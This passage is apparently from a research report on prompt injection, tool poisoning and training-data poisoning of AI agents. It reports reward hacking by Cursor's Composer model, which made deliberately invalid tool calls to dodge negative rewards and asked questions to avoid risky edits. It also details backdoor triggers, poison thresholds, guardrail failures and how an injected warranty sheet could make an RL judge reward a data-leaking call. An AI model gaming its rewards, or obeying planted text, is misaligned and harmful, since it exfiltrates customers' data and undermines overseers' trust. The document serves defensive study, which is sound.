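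The 97% rate applies to questions the attacker picked. If users ask about something else, the search is unlikely to return the planted texts. An attacker who targets a support agent can guess users' questions more easily than most attackers can, because shoppers ask about refunds every day.

Anyone who can edit a source the collection draws from could write the hostile text. Zou and colleagues mention Wikipedia editors, website owners and, for a company's private documents, an insider. The agent reads the text after the search and before it answers. In the trace, the text appears as a search result, or beside the user's question if the system searches automatically. If the text misleads the agent, the trace contains a confident wrong answer and a document that supports it. The agent may instead rely on the other passages and answer correctly, in which case the trace looks ordinary and may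 contain no refusal. An attacker could use the same method to deliver a command instead of a false answer, but Zou and colleagues note that detectors catch injected instructions more easily.

### Tool descriptions

Agents also read text before they begin any task. Many connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the agent's software loads the name and description of every tool on that server into the model's context. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for attacks that put hostile instructions in those descriptions.

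Invariant Labs, a security company, tested the attack on Cursor, a coding agent. The company built a tool for adding two numbers, with a hidden instruction in its description to read credential files and pass their contents in an extra parameter. Cursor asked the user for approval and then followed the instruction, but the approval window did not display the full contents of the call. In another test, the adding tool's description made Cursor redirect messages sent through a separate, trusted email tool, even though the user had named a different recipient. The change was visible in the log only in the contents of the call.

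Whoever runs a tool server can write its descriptions and change them after the customer has approved the tool. Invariant Labs calls such a change a rug pull. Two traces with the same tool name in part 2 may therefore come from sessions in which the agent read different descriptions. Telling them apart requires logging the description itself, or at least a fingerprint of it.

A hostile web page affects only the sessions in which an agent opens it, but a tool description is present in every session of every tenant that installs the tool and loads the description. If 200 such tenants each run 500 sessions a week, one edited sentence in the description reaches 100,000 sessions a week, even if no agent calls the tool.

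The largest early test, *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), used tools from 45 real MCP servers. It added a poisoned tool to each agent's list, gave the agent an ordinary request, and recorded which calls the agent tried to make. It counted an attack as successful only if the agent used a legitimate tool to do the harm. Across 20 model settings the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective attacks changed one detail of a call the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Letting a model reason before acting could make attacks more successful. Qwen3-8B complied in 14.0% of cases with reasoning off and 41.8% with it on. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

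MCPTox also tested injections designed for tool results by placing them in tool descriptions, where they almost never worked. A command in a new search result is the latest thing the model has read, whereas the model reads a tool description among many others, long before it acts. Effective descriptions specified when to act, what to do and why it was supposedly necessary.

The highest refusal rate in Wang and colleagues' tests was under 3%, and most failed attacks failed because the agent ignored the poisoned description. A trace of such a session would look completely normal after part 2. If the agent obeyed, what the trace shows depends on what was logged. Some logs store only calls and their results, so they omit part 2 and the hostile text in it. The agent then appears to send out an account record in response to a plain refund request, which, as explained earlier, is worse to train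 on than the full trace.

### False facts without a command

A filter can recognise a command by its form. For example, an instruction to send an account record elsewhere addresses the agent and has nothing to do with the shopper's refund. A false statement that the approved refund is £55 is about the refund and doesn't address the agent, so it looks just like the true statement in part 7. It is an attack because it uses a stranger's warranty sheet to set an amount that should come from shop A's database.

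*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines planted text as an attack if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. The researchers built 90 cases in which the user's request either settled the targeted decision or identified the record or procedure that did. In one, a buyer's evidence supports a refund of $1,074.99, but the platform's order record authorises $899.99. For each case, they wrote different texts aimed at the same harmful result. The table gives average success rates for five models, with examples adapted to the kettle. The filter is a language model that removes suspected injections before the agent sees them.

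| What the planted text tries to change | Kettle example | No defence | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | A demand for a £55 refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule | Policy adds postage to refunds for faulty goods | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The available actions | The system rejects refunds below £55 | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The expected consequences | A smaller refund will trigger a bank dispute | 13.7% | 2.7% |
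| The meaning of a record | The £40 in the order record excludes postage | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | The approved refund is £55 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Without a defence, plain demands worked about as well as the other attacks. In tests with GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the filter completely removed 78 to 85% of the demands but only 26 to 34% of the false facts and false readings of records. The gap remained after the researchers reworded the attacks to evade a separate detector, so phrasing alone does not explain it.

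Checks on tool calls did not solve the problem either. One system that limits which calls an agent may make reduced average attack success only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because an inflated refund uses the same tool as a correct one. Checking whether a source has the authority to make a statement also misses some false statements. If the shopper lies about the kettle being faulty, she is still the person the shop would normally ask. Zhang and colleagues class that as misinformation, which usually takes independent evidence to detect.

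### How common hostile text is

Khodayari and colleagues produced the most complete public count of injections on web pages. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 typical injection phrases, then checked the matches by hand, in groups and individually. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

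Few of them resembled the kettle attack. In a larger set of 15,387 injections, which included some from two other sources, the most common aim was to make an AI system produce rubbish. Many others tried to stop AI systems from reusing content, or to expose automated visitors. Only 13 tried to extract secrets or hidden instructions. The injections tended to stay online, though. About two thirds of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection in that copy.

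The count is a minimum because a search for known English phrases misses reworded and foreign-language commands, and would miss almost every false fact like those in the previous table. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages behind a login, and a site can show hostile text to AI agents while hiding it from crawlers.

Google searched several editions of the same archive and reported its findings on its security blog. It looked for common phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people review the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, instructions meant to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the increase could have started from a very low base. It judged most of the attempts unsophisticated.

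A few injected prompts are specific enough to cause real losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes payloads found by the security company Forcepoint, including complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment and a command to delete files. The article does not report that any agent obeyed them.

None of these studies measured how often a working agent encounters hostile text. Agents do not visit web pages at random, and a support agent may mostly read attachments that web crawlers never reach. The 0.1% exposure rate in the earlier worked example is therefore still not based on any measurement.

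### How often agents obey it

Real injections from the web rarely succeed. In the summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for closed commercial models. The models had no tools and only had to write a summary, so the test measured how readily they followed stray instructions, not how often an agent would take a harmful action.

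Attacks written for a particular agent work much better. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a virtual machine with working test accounts for email and chat, and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Their attacks were designed to steal information, weaken security settings, run untrusted code or transfer money.

| Model | Group chat (15 attacks) | Email (50) | Local file (50) | Code repository (4) | Public web post (50) | All (169) |
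|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

The totals depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed 18 times, 15 of them in group chats, where OpenClaw had labelled the attacker's words as the user's. It obeyed once in 150 attempts through email, files and web posts. The repository column covers only four attacks, and Zhao and colleagues did not repeat runs to measure chance variation. They ran the tests in spring 2026 on models that were recent then, and newer ones may behave differently.

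*Beyond Instruction Override*, by Amazon researchers, reports rates in a similar range, from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection as a problem that developers cannot simply solve and leave behind.

Multiplying eight pages in a million by a 10 or 20% success rate would not give the number of hijacked traces, because most of those pages contain crude text aimed at web scrapers, while the higher success rates come from attacks that researchers designed for agents with powerful tools. A hostile tenant chooses what its own agent reads, so only the success rate matters in that case.

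Agents that do not follow planted text often show no sign of having noticed it. In the Amazon tests, another model classified how agents responded to such text. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the text in 12.0% of traces, openly resisted in 44.3% and did not visibly react in 43.4%. GLM-5 followed it about as often, in 12.9%, but openly resisted in only 25.1% and did not visibly react in 61.5%. A provider that counted only explicit refusals would miss most of the sessions in which GLM-5 read hostile text and did not follow it.

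## The 2025 experiment that trained agents on hijacked traces

When an agent obeys planted text, the harm stays in that session unless a developer trains a model on the session's record and the model learns the harmful behavior. Boisvert and colleagues, most of whom work at the business-software company ServiceNow or the Quebec AI institute Mila, tested this step in *Malice in Agentland*. They posted the paper in October 2025, presented it at a conference in May 2026, and revised it again that August.

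### What the attacker controls

The paper compares attackers with different kinds of access. In direct poisoning, the attacker supplies finished traces in which a harmless-looking piece of text, the trigger, comes just before a harmful action. In the base-model attack, the attacker publishes a model that already contains a backdoor, and a developer downloads it and trains it further. In environment poisoning, the attacker touches neither the dataset nor the model, only a web page or a tool that an agent will meet while the developer is collecting traces. (Environment poisoning is "threat model 2" in the first version of the paper and "threat model 3" in the current one.)

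A customer of a shared service can change what an agent reads, as can a stranger who publishes a web page, but a customer normally cannot write finished traces into the provider's dataset or replace its base model. Environment poisoning is therefore the closest match to the kettle case. The other two attacks are still useful because the researchers used them to measure how much poison is needed and how long its effects last.

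### How the teacher's mistake reaches the student

In this experiment, the developer records the sessions of a stronger "teacher" model as it works through tasks, then uses supervised fine-tuning to train a smaller "student" model to reproduce the teacher's actions.

The customer-service test used tau-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent with shop tools helps a simulated customer. In the retail traces, the teacher model, Qwen-2.5-72B, played the agent and GPT-4o played the customer. The attacker controlled one of the tools. When the teacher called it, the tool returned the usual data along with an instruction, presented as a compulsory compliance check, to send the customer's name, address and email to a logging tool before continuing. The teacher treated the check as genuine, sent the data, and went on with the customer's request.

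The web test used WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. Hidden text on a page claimed that the content was unavailable until the agent registered its goal at an outside address. The researchers had given the agent an action that could send data to any address, and the teacher used it to register its goal.

In the web test, the teacher explored the sites without a fixed task, and another model then read each trace and wrote down a goal that the session seemed to have achieved. Models also ranked the traces by quality, and the better traces went into the training set. Hijacked traces got through because a session with one extra call can still look like competent browsing. Boisvert, Puri and Drouin explain in *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* that the agent still completes its main task, so the developer records the harmful pair as valid training data.

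The paper's general description of the attack has a part that these tests left out. It writes the hostile observation as

o† = (o, t, j)

where o is the ordinary content, t is a trigger and j is the injected instruction that makes the teacher misbehave. An attacker would ideally want the student to connect the harmful action with t. The attacker could then set off the student with a harmless-looking phrase, and there would be no instruction for a filter to find. In the environment-poisoning tests, however, the injection itself served as the trigger, so t and j were the same text. Whether a student would learn to react to t alone is uncertain, since j is also in view during training and explains the action much better.

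### What the student learned

The researchers put the same injection in front of the student before and after fine-tuning.

| | Customer service (tau-Bench) | Web (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Hijacked samples in training | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Obeyed the injection before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Obeyed the injection after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.65% |
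| Completed tasks before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Completed tasks after fine-tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |

Training on the hijacked traces made the student obey injections far more often, as comparison with the "before" figures shows. Ordinary prompt injection therefore explains only part of the student's obedience, although Boisvert and colleagues raise the objection that it could explain all of it.

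The size of the increase is harder to interpret because the baseline was the student before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning also taught it to use the tools. A student that can barely use a shop's tools may fail to carry out an injected instruction for the same reason it fails to carry out a refund. A fairer comparison would be a student trained on the same number of clean traces and then shown the injection. If that student obeyed 40% of the time on tau-Bench, for example, the hijacked traces would account for the rise from 40% to 100%, and general competence for the rest of the increase.

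Direct poisoning doesn't have this problem. Its trigger on tau-Bench was a privacy notice at the end of a customer's record, and on the web it was a hidden paragraph of bland prose about website accessibility. Neither text contains an instruction, so a student model that responds by sending out data must have learned to do so in training. The direct tests are therefore cleaner evidence that training on the trigger text paired with the action changes the model, although their attacker has more access than a tenant would.

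Fine-tuning on hijacked traces raised the student models' scores above those of models with no training on these tasks, but the poison itself brought no visible benefit. After fine-tuning on clean traces, the same 7-billion-parameter model completed 41.7% of the tau-Bench tasks, which is within the margin of error of the 43.8% in the table. With direct poisoning at 5%, it completed 35.4%. Boisvert and colleagues call the improvement the perfect camouflage, because a developer might choose the compromised model for its higher score. A developer with no clean model to compare would not see that clean traces bring a similar improvement.

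Backdoors may be harder to hide in stronger models. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in newer reasoning models that work as coding agents, with success rates of up to 96.2%. Fine-tuning on poisoned traces alone made these models worse at coding, so the researchers repaired the damage with a round of reinforcement learning. They assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process. A tenant couldn't add this step, but a provider might unknowingly do the repair if reinforcement learning is the next stage of its own pipeline.

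*Kerkoporta* also reports that the attack almost stopped working when the poisoned traces left out the sentences in which the model acknowledges the trigger in its reasoning. Syros and colleagues wrote these sentences themselves, but a teacher that obeys an injection may well write them unprompted, for instance by noting that a compliance check is required. This is a guess, but if so, environment poisoning would produce the sentences without the attacker having to write them.

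### How many poisoned samples it took

Boisvert and colleagues looked for the smallest effective dose with direct poisoning, where they could set the number of poisoned samples exactly. On tau-Bench, out of about 4,000 samples, the 7-billion-parameter model responded as follows:

| Poisoned samples | Share of the data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0% |
| 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |
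| 200 | 5% | 99.7% |

On tau-Bench, adding 20 poisoned samples raised the attack's success rate from near zero to near 100%. On the web benchmark, 225 poisoned samples, or 0.5% of the data, was the lowest number that had any effect. The ServiceNow article reports more generally that poisoning 2% of the traces was enough for a success rate above 80%. That cannot be true of both benchmarks, because poisoning 2% of the traces on tau-Bench produced a success rate of only about 1%.

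Where the jump occurs on tau-Bench may be partly due to chance. In the *SilentCall* experiments, runs that differed only in their random seed had very different results when the amount of poison was near the threshold. The number of passes through the data also matters. The tau-Bench students trained for up to five passes, so they could see each of the 100 samples five times. The attack might need more samples if a provider trains on its customers' traces only once.

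Larger student models were no safer. At a 5% poison rate, attack success on tau-Bench was 47% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 99.7% for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion. Hu and colleagues, whose attacker poisoned only the pretraining text, saw a similar trend in smaller models. With their most effective poison, attack success was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. These results give some reason to fear that larger models are more vulnerable, though all the models tested are small compared with those that large providers deploy.

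The trigger's wording mattered a great deal. In the web tests, Boisvert and colleagues replaced the paragraph about accessibility with random-looking request and session codes.

| Trigger | Attack success with 5% poison | With 25% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose, 100 tokens | 98.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary prose, 500 tokens | 90.9% | 100% |
| Random codes, 100 tokens | 8.4% | 59.0% |
| Random codes, 500 tokens | 0.6% | 67.9% |

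The researchers suggest that random codes lack the patterns of natural language, so the model needs many more examples to connect them with an action. An attacker who wants a trigger that no honest tenant will produce by accident therefore needs more poisoned samples. As the poison rate rose, the model's task success with the 100-token random trigger also fell, from 21.6% to 11.4%. The warranty sheet in the kettle case is ordinary prose, which is easier to learn.

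The choice of harmful action also affects whether the agent finishes its task. In one variation, the triggered agent had to visit the attacker's website instead of leaking the user's goal. The attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks because it had left the sites where it needed to work. Leaking data suits this kind of attack better because it takes only one call. The agent can then return to its task, and the session still ends well enough to pass a filter that checks outcomes.

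### Whether guardrails would have caught the traces

The hijacked traces in these experiments contain blatant injections, so a developer might hope to find them before training. Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, on the poisoned data. They counted a detection only if the guardrail flagged the correct turn of the session.

| Guardrail | Web: detected | Web: false alarms | Customer service: detected | Customer service: false alarms |
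|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard detected even less in the hijacked traces than in the directly poisoned data, which contained no injections. The researchers think the injected text also works on these two guardrails, since they too are language models reading the attacker's instructions. GPT-OSS-Safeguard instead reacted to card numbers and addresses in the customer's own messages and overlooked the tool output that contained the attack.

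Would the surviving traces still be enough to poison a student? The paper argues that they would. It puts the number of web samples left after AprielGuard at 372, which is what a detection rate of 70% would leave. The rate in the table gives a slightly higher number:

1,242 × (1 − 0.693) ≈ 381

Both numbers are above the 225 that had some effect under direct poisoning. On tau-Bench, 158 of the 200 hijacked samples would remain, which is more than the 100 that gave 97% success.

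This argument is reasonable, but the thresholds come from a different attack, which used a harmless-looking trigger. A student that already obeys the injection 41% of the time may need fewer samples to reach a high rate. But 225 web samples produced only a weak effect, so 381 might not produce a rate of 91.65%. Training a student on the filtered data would settle the question.

Counting only alarms raised on the right turn also makes GPT-OSS-Safeguard look worse than it might be as a filter. A provider that discards the whole session after any alarm doesn't need to know which turn triggered it. If the guardrail raised alarms on hijacked sessions about as often as on honest ones, around 100 of the 200 hijacked sessions would be removed, along with half of the honest data. It would still be a bad filter, because the hijacked share would stay at 5%.

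Guardrails did little better when they monitored the finished agent and ended the session if they raised an alarm. On tau-Bench, the student trained on hijacked traces leaked data in 100% of cases with either LlamaFirewall or Granite Guardian running. On the web, LlamaFirewall lowered the rate from 91.65% to 84.55%, and Granite Guardian made no real difference.

The first version of the paper also tested GPT-5 models as judges of the agent's actions. On web tasks, GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action without a false alarm, while the full GPT-5 caught 29%. On customer service tasks, GPT-5 mini caught none and raised false alarms in 89% of cases. A call that sends data to an outside address stands out among clicks and searches. But a shop's agents routinely look up and pass on customer records, so the judge needs the customer's request to distinguish theft from legitimate use.

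### Whether later training removes the behaviour

Developers usually fine-tune a model more than once, and a provider that updates its shared model every few weeks keeps training it indefinitely. If later rounds of ordinary training erased the hijacked behaviour, the attack would matter much less.

Boisvert and colleagues found that further training on clean data did not remove the attack. They took models trained on data that was half poisoned and fine-tuned them on thousands of clean samples. Attack success stayed above 90% on tau-Bench and near 100% on WebArena. When they trained only a small adapter on 500 or 1,000 clean samples, attack success stayed at 100%. They also tried Watch the Weights, a method that looks for unusual behaviour inside the model. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on tau-Bench and all of them on WebArena, because the data used to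 set its baseline for normal behaviour did not resemble the tasks.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for software agents. Before further training, every backdoored model uploaded a file of credentials in 100% of tests where a certain comment appeared in the code. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean traces, followed by reinforcement learning on clean tasks.

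| Model size | Attack success at the start | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Differences in the set-ups probably explain much of the gap. Zhan and colleagues made 3,000 updates to the weights. The largest clean run on tau-Bench made about 310 (5,000 samples, two passes, batches of 32), at a tenth of the learning rate used to plant the backdoor. Only 70 of those 5,000 samples were airline customer-service traces like the test tasks, and the rest came from a general tool-use dataset. Zhan and colleagues used clean traces from the same kind of work as their tests, which is closer to what a provider would do if it trained on its customers' sessions.

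They also offer an account of when clean training erodes a backdoor. Let L_bd be the loss on the backdoor, which is low when the model reliably produces the harmful action after the trigger. One step of clean training with learning rate η changes it to approximately

L_bd(new) ≈ L_bd(old) − η · (G_bd · G_cl)

where G_bd and G_cl are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive, and clean training makes the backdoor stronger as a side effect. If they point in opposite directions, clean training wears it away. The starting value matters as well. Among models with similar gradients, the weakest backdoors kept 23% success after clean fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. The formula describes a single small step, so it is only a rough guide to thousands of them.

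The tau-Bench persistence test began with a model trained on half-poisoned data, which gave the backdoor an unusually strong start. A backdoor learned from a few hundred hijacked traces in a large dataset might fade sooner. Attackers who control the model before release can make a backdoor last longer. Zhan and colleagues refined theirs for both strength and gradient direction, which raised the share of attacks that survived clean fine-tuning in the 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 74%. A tenant has no such control over the weights, but it can keep sending hijacked sessions so that each update restores what the previous one weakened.

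Neither group found that reinforcement learning on clean tasks weakened the attack. Boisvert and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter model with 5% direct poison and ran GRPO on 200 retail tasks that contained no trigger, rewarding the model for completing the task. Over three passes, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, attack success after reinforcement learning stayed within two points of its level after fine-tuning. When they moved the trigger to the first possible position in the session, it rose from 6% to 12% in the 30-billion-parameter model. Each figure is based on 100 test cases, so that rise is six cases.

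Poison from pretraining can last even longer. In the largest agent that Hu and colleagues built, attacks using the file-path trigger succeeded 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO, although all the data in these stages was clean.

GRPO can discourage only what the model does during training. If the trigger never appears in the training tasks, the model never takes the harmful action, so GRPO can't penalise it. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that future work try process rewards, which score each step of a session and could penalise the extra call even when the refund goes through. But process rewards would have the same limitation on clean tasks. The tasks would need to contain hostile text, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger would have to hope that some of the varied injections are similar enough to it.

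*RAISED* (2026) builds training data on that principle, with supervised targets instead of rewards. It places injections in a trace's tool outputs and trains the model to take the actions that a frozen copy would take in the same session without the injection. The hostile text is of the same sort as in a hijacked trace, and only the target action differs. No replication of the environment-poisoning experiment has turned up so far, nor has any test of process rewards against it.

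### From one developer to many tenants

In *Malice in Agentland*, one developer collects traces from one teacher in simulated environments, trains a student on them and tests that student. The experiment has no separate customers, so the hijacked session reaches the dataset without passing through anyone's opt-out settings, de-identification or account limits. The researchers also put the trigger into the test tasks, whereas the attacker in the kettle case has to get it into the travel agency's sessions.

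One set of results comes close to showing an attack crossing from one customer's agent to another's. The researchers trained student models on poisoned retail traces, then tested them as airline agents with the trigger present.

| Poisoned share of the retail traces | Attack success as airline agent, 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| 25% | 36.8% | 91.0% |
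| 50% | 54.6% | 98.1% |

Most of the behavior that the larger model learned from the retail tasks carried over to the airline tasks. In the smaller model, hardly any did (5%), although it had leaked data in 47% of the retail tests. The poisoning was direct, and both sets of tasks come from the same benchmark and share a format. Still, this result is better evidence than the headline results that an attack on tenant A can affect tenant B, because the problem would be much smaller if a shared model showed the harmful behavior only in the kind of business where it learned it.

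Having to place the trigger twice is a real obstacle for an attacker who works through warranty sheets, but less of one for an attacker who controls a tool. In the tau-Bench attack, the injection came back in a tool's output. If a shop and a travel agency both connect their agents to the same compromised tool, its output can hijack the shop's session before training and then trigger the attack in the updated model at the travel agency. The travel agency's agent would have been exposed to that injection anyway, but training makes it fall for the injection nearly always instead of sometimes.

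The experiment also leaves open whether the attack would work in a dataset as large as a provider's. In the invented figures for the kettle case, a hostile tenant got 200 hijacked traces into training, the same number as in the tau-Bench experiment. Those 200 made up 5% of the tau-Bench data, but would make up only 0.1% of the provider's data if it kept a fifth of its million sessions. In earlier work on language models, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, which suggests that 200 might still be enough. The results on the two benchmarks cannot confirm this for agents, because Boisvert and colleagues changed the amount of poison without separately changing the amount of clean data.

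The experiment also did not vary how many sessions showed the teacher resisting the injection, although those are the clean examples most likely to counteract the attack.

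## Products that learn from live use, and how their rewards can be corrupted, 2025 to 2026

In *Malice in Agentland*, a developer collected and filtered traces, then trained a student model on them. Some products now repeat that cycle continuously on their customers' sessions. Those customers supply both the text the agent reads and, through their reactions, the rewards for reinforcement learning.

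### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, whose coding agent Invariant Labs attacked with a poisoned tool description, began training on live use with Tab, its autocomplete model. Cursor runs Tab on every user action, over 400 million times a day, and trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported that the version released that September made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher accept rate.

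*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's model for editing code and running commands. Cursor serves the current version of the model to its users. Software on the users' side records how they respond, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then updates all the model's weights, tests the new version, and deploys it if the tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

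Cursor uses live sessions because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. The speed also means that most sessions come from the current checkpoint or one very close to it, which keeps the attempts fresh for reinforcement learning. Even then, Jackson and colleagues found the rewards noisy and needed large batches to see progress.

Cursor tested versions of Composer 1.5 on different groups of users. With the trained version, the measure of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor's post gives no margins of error.

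In the kettle case, some weeks passed between tenant A's session and tenant B's update. In a loop like Cursor's, a behaviour rewarded in the morning could be in the model other users receive by the evening. That leaves little time for people to review traces, and the tests before deployment check for a drop in performance. The poisoned customer-service student models in the previous section completed about as many tasks as cleanly trained ones, so they could easily have passed a test of ordinary performance.

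### Two flaws that reached the weights

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better reward without doing better work. In the first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward.

Training favoured this because a broken call scored better than an attempt that would probably fail. Cursor does not publish its reward values, but suppose success earned +1 and failure −1. A task with a 20% chance of success would then earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call would earn 0. Cursor fixed the flaw by counting broken calls as negative examples.

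The second flaw was that part of the reward came from the code Composer changed, so it could not be penalised for code it did not write. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward would eventually make asking worse than editing, and the editing rate kept falling. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

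Nobody attacked Composer in either case, but the two flaws show that a mistake in a live reward, even one as small as a rule about which examples to discard, can change the weights of a shared model. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) studied a deliberate version in the laboratory, in which an attacker adds a small amount of poisoned data containing a trigger to a reinforcement-learning dataset, so that harmful answers earn positive rewards and refusals earn penalties. This attack requires write access to the dataset, which Cursor users don't have.

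Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes reward hacking easier to catch. In a simulated benchmark, a hack just raises the score, but real users complain when the work is bad, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. This argument is good when the person giving feedback can see the damage, as a programmer can when edits are missing. The shopper with the kettle sees only her refund. The argument also assumes that users want the product to work, which may not be true of a hostile tenant.

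### A judge that reads the next message

Cursor does not publish the details of how it turns reactions into rewards, but *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives its full method for doing so, including the prompts. The paper's system, built for research, trains the model behind OpenClaw, the personal agent whose group chats were easy to attack. Users' devices send each interaction to a server, which trains the model while continuing to answer requests.

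The system learns from what follows each of the agent's actions, either a message from the user or the output of a tool. A second language model, the judge, reads the action and what followed, then scores the action +1 (good), −1 (bad) or 0 (unclear). For example, a reply gets +1 if the user says thanks and −1 if the user asks for the same thing again. The judge can score an action several times, in which case the majority score is used.

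The judge also decides whether the new text contains a useful correction. If a user writes that the agent should have checked the file first, the judge turns this into a hint of one to three sentences. The system adds the hint to the agent's original prompt and runs the model again to get its new word probabilities. These become the training target, so the model learns to act as though it had received the hint from the start. The hint provides a separate target for every token, instead of the single number that a vote gives for a whole response.

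Wang and colleagues tested the system with three users simulated by a language model. A student wanted homework answers that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Learning a user's preference took an average of 15.0 sessions when each user trained a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter model, and 10.3 when all three trained one shared model.

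The server labels each session to keep users' conversations apart, but the faster learning suggests that training on one user's sessions also changed the model for the others. Wang and colleagues think the three preferences were related, which would explain why sharing helped. The transfer was harmless and all three users were honest, but the result is still one of the few measurements of users affecting each other through shared weights.

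### One hostile tool output, two training signals

Searches of preprints on 4 December 2026 found no study of an attack on OpenClaw-RL. The example below, in which the kettle agent runs on OpenClaw-RL, is therefore an inference from the system's design.

After the agent obeys the warranty sheet and sends the record, the sending tool returns a confirmation, and the judge scores the call. The judge's prompt contains the agent's output, the confirmation, and an instruction to score successful, error-free tool output positively, but it has no field for the shopper's original request. Because the call did succeed, the judge will probably vote +1 without the attacker having to deceive it.

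In the personal-agent setting, the system uses this vote directly as the training weight, without comparing the response with other attempts. It updates the model after every 16 samples, so the hijacked call could make up a sixteenth of one update. Other settings add the average vote for a step to the score for the whole task. If the completed refund scored 1 and the step that leaked data got an average vote of +1, that step would receive a total of 2.

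Boisvert and colleagues suggested that rewards for individual steps might penalise an extra call that an outcome check misses. Under this scoring rule, step rewards would reinforce the extra call. A different OpenClaw-RL prompt, for agents that solve problems with tools, does show the judge the original problem and the steps so far. A judge with that prompt would be more likely to detect that a refund does not require sending a record away, but its input would also include the warranty sheet.

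The hint works on an earlier step, the agent's decision to open the attachment. What came next was the hostile sheet itself, so the judge reads it while looking for a correction. Suppose the judge accepts the false rule and writes a hint that every refund requires sending the account record for verification. The system adds this hint to the prompt the agent had *before* it opened the sheet. For each likely token v, training then uses

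A_v = w_v × clip( log π(v | prompt + hint) − log π(v | prompt), −1, +1 )

Here w_v is the model's original probability for the token, rescaled across the model's four most likely tokens, and the clip keeps the difference between −1 and +1. A positive A_v raises the token's probability, while a negative one lowers it. The table applies the formula, with invented probabilities, to the token that selects the agent's next tool.

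| Next tool | Without hint | With hint | Clipped difference | A_v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the attachment | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Look up the order | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Send the record | 0.03 | 0.60 | +1 | +0.03 |
| Issue the refund | 0.01 | 0.04 | +1 | +0.01 |

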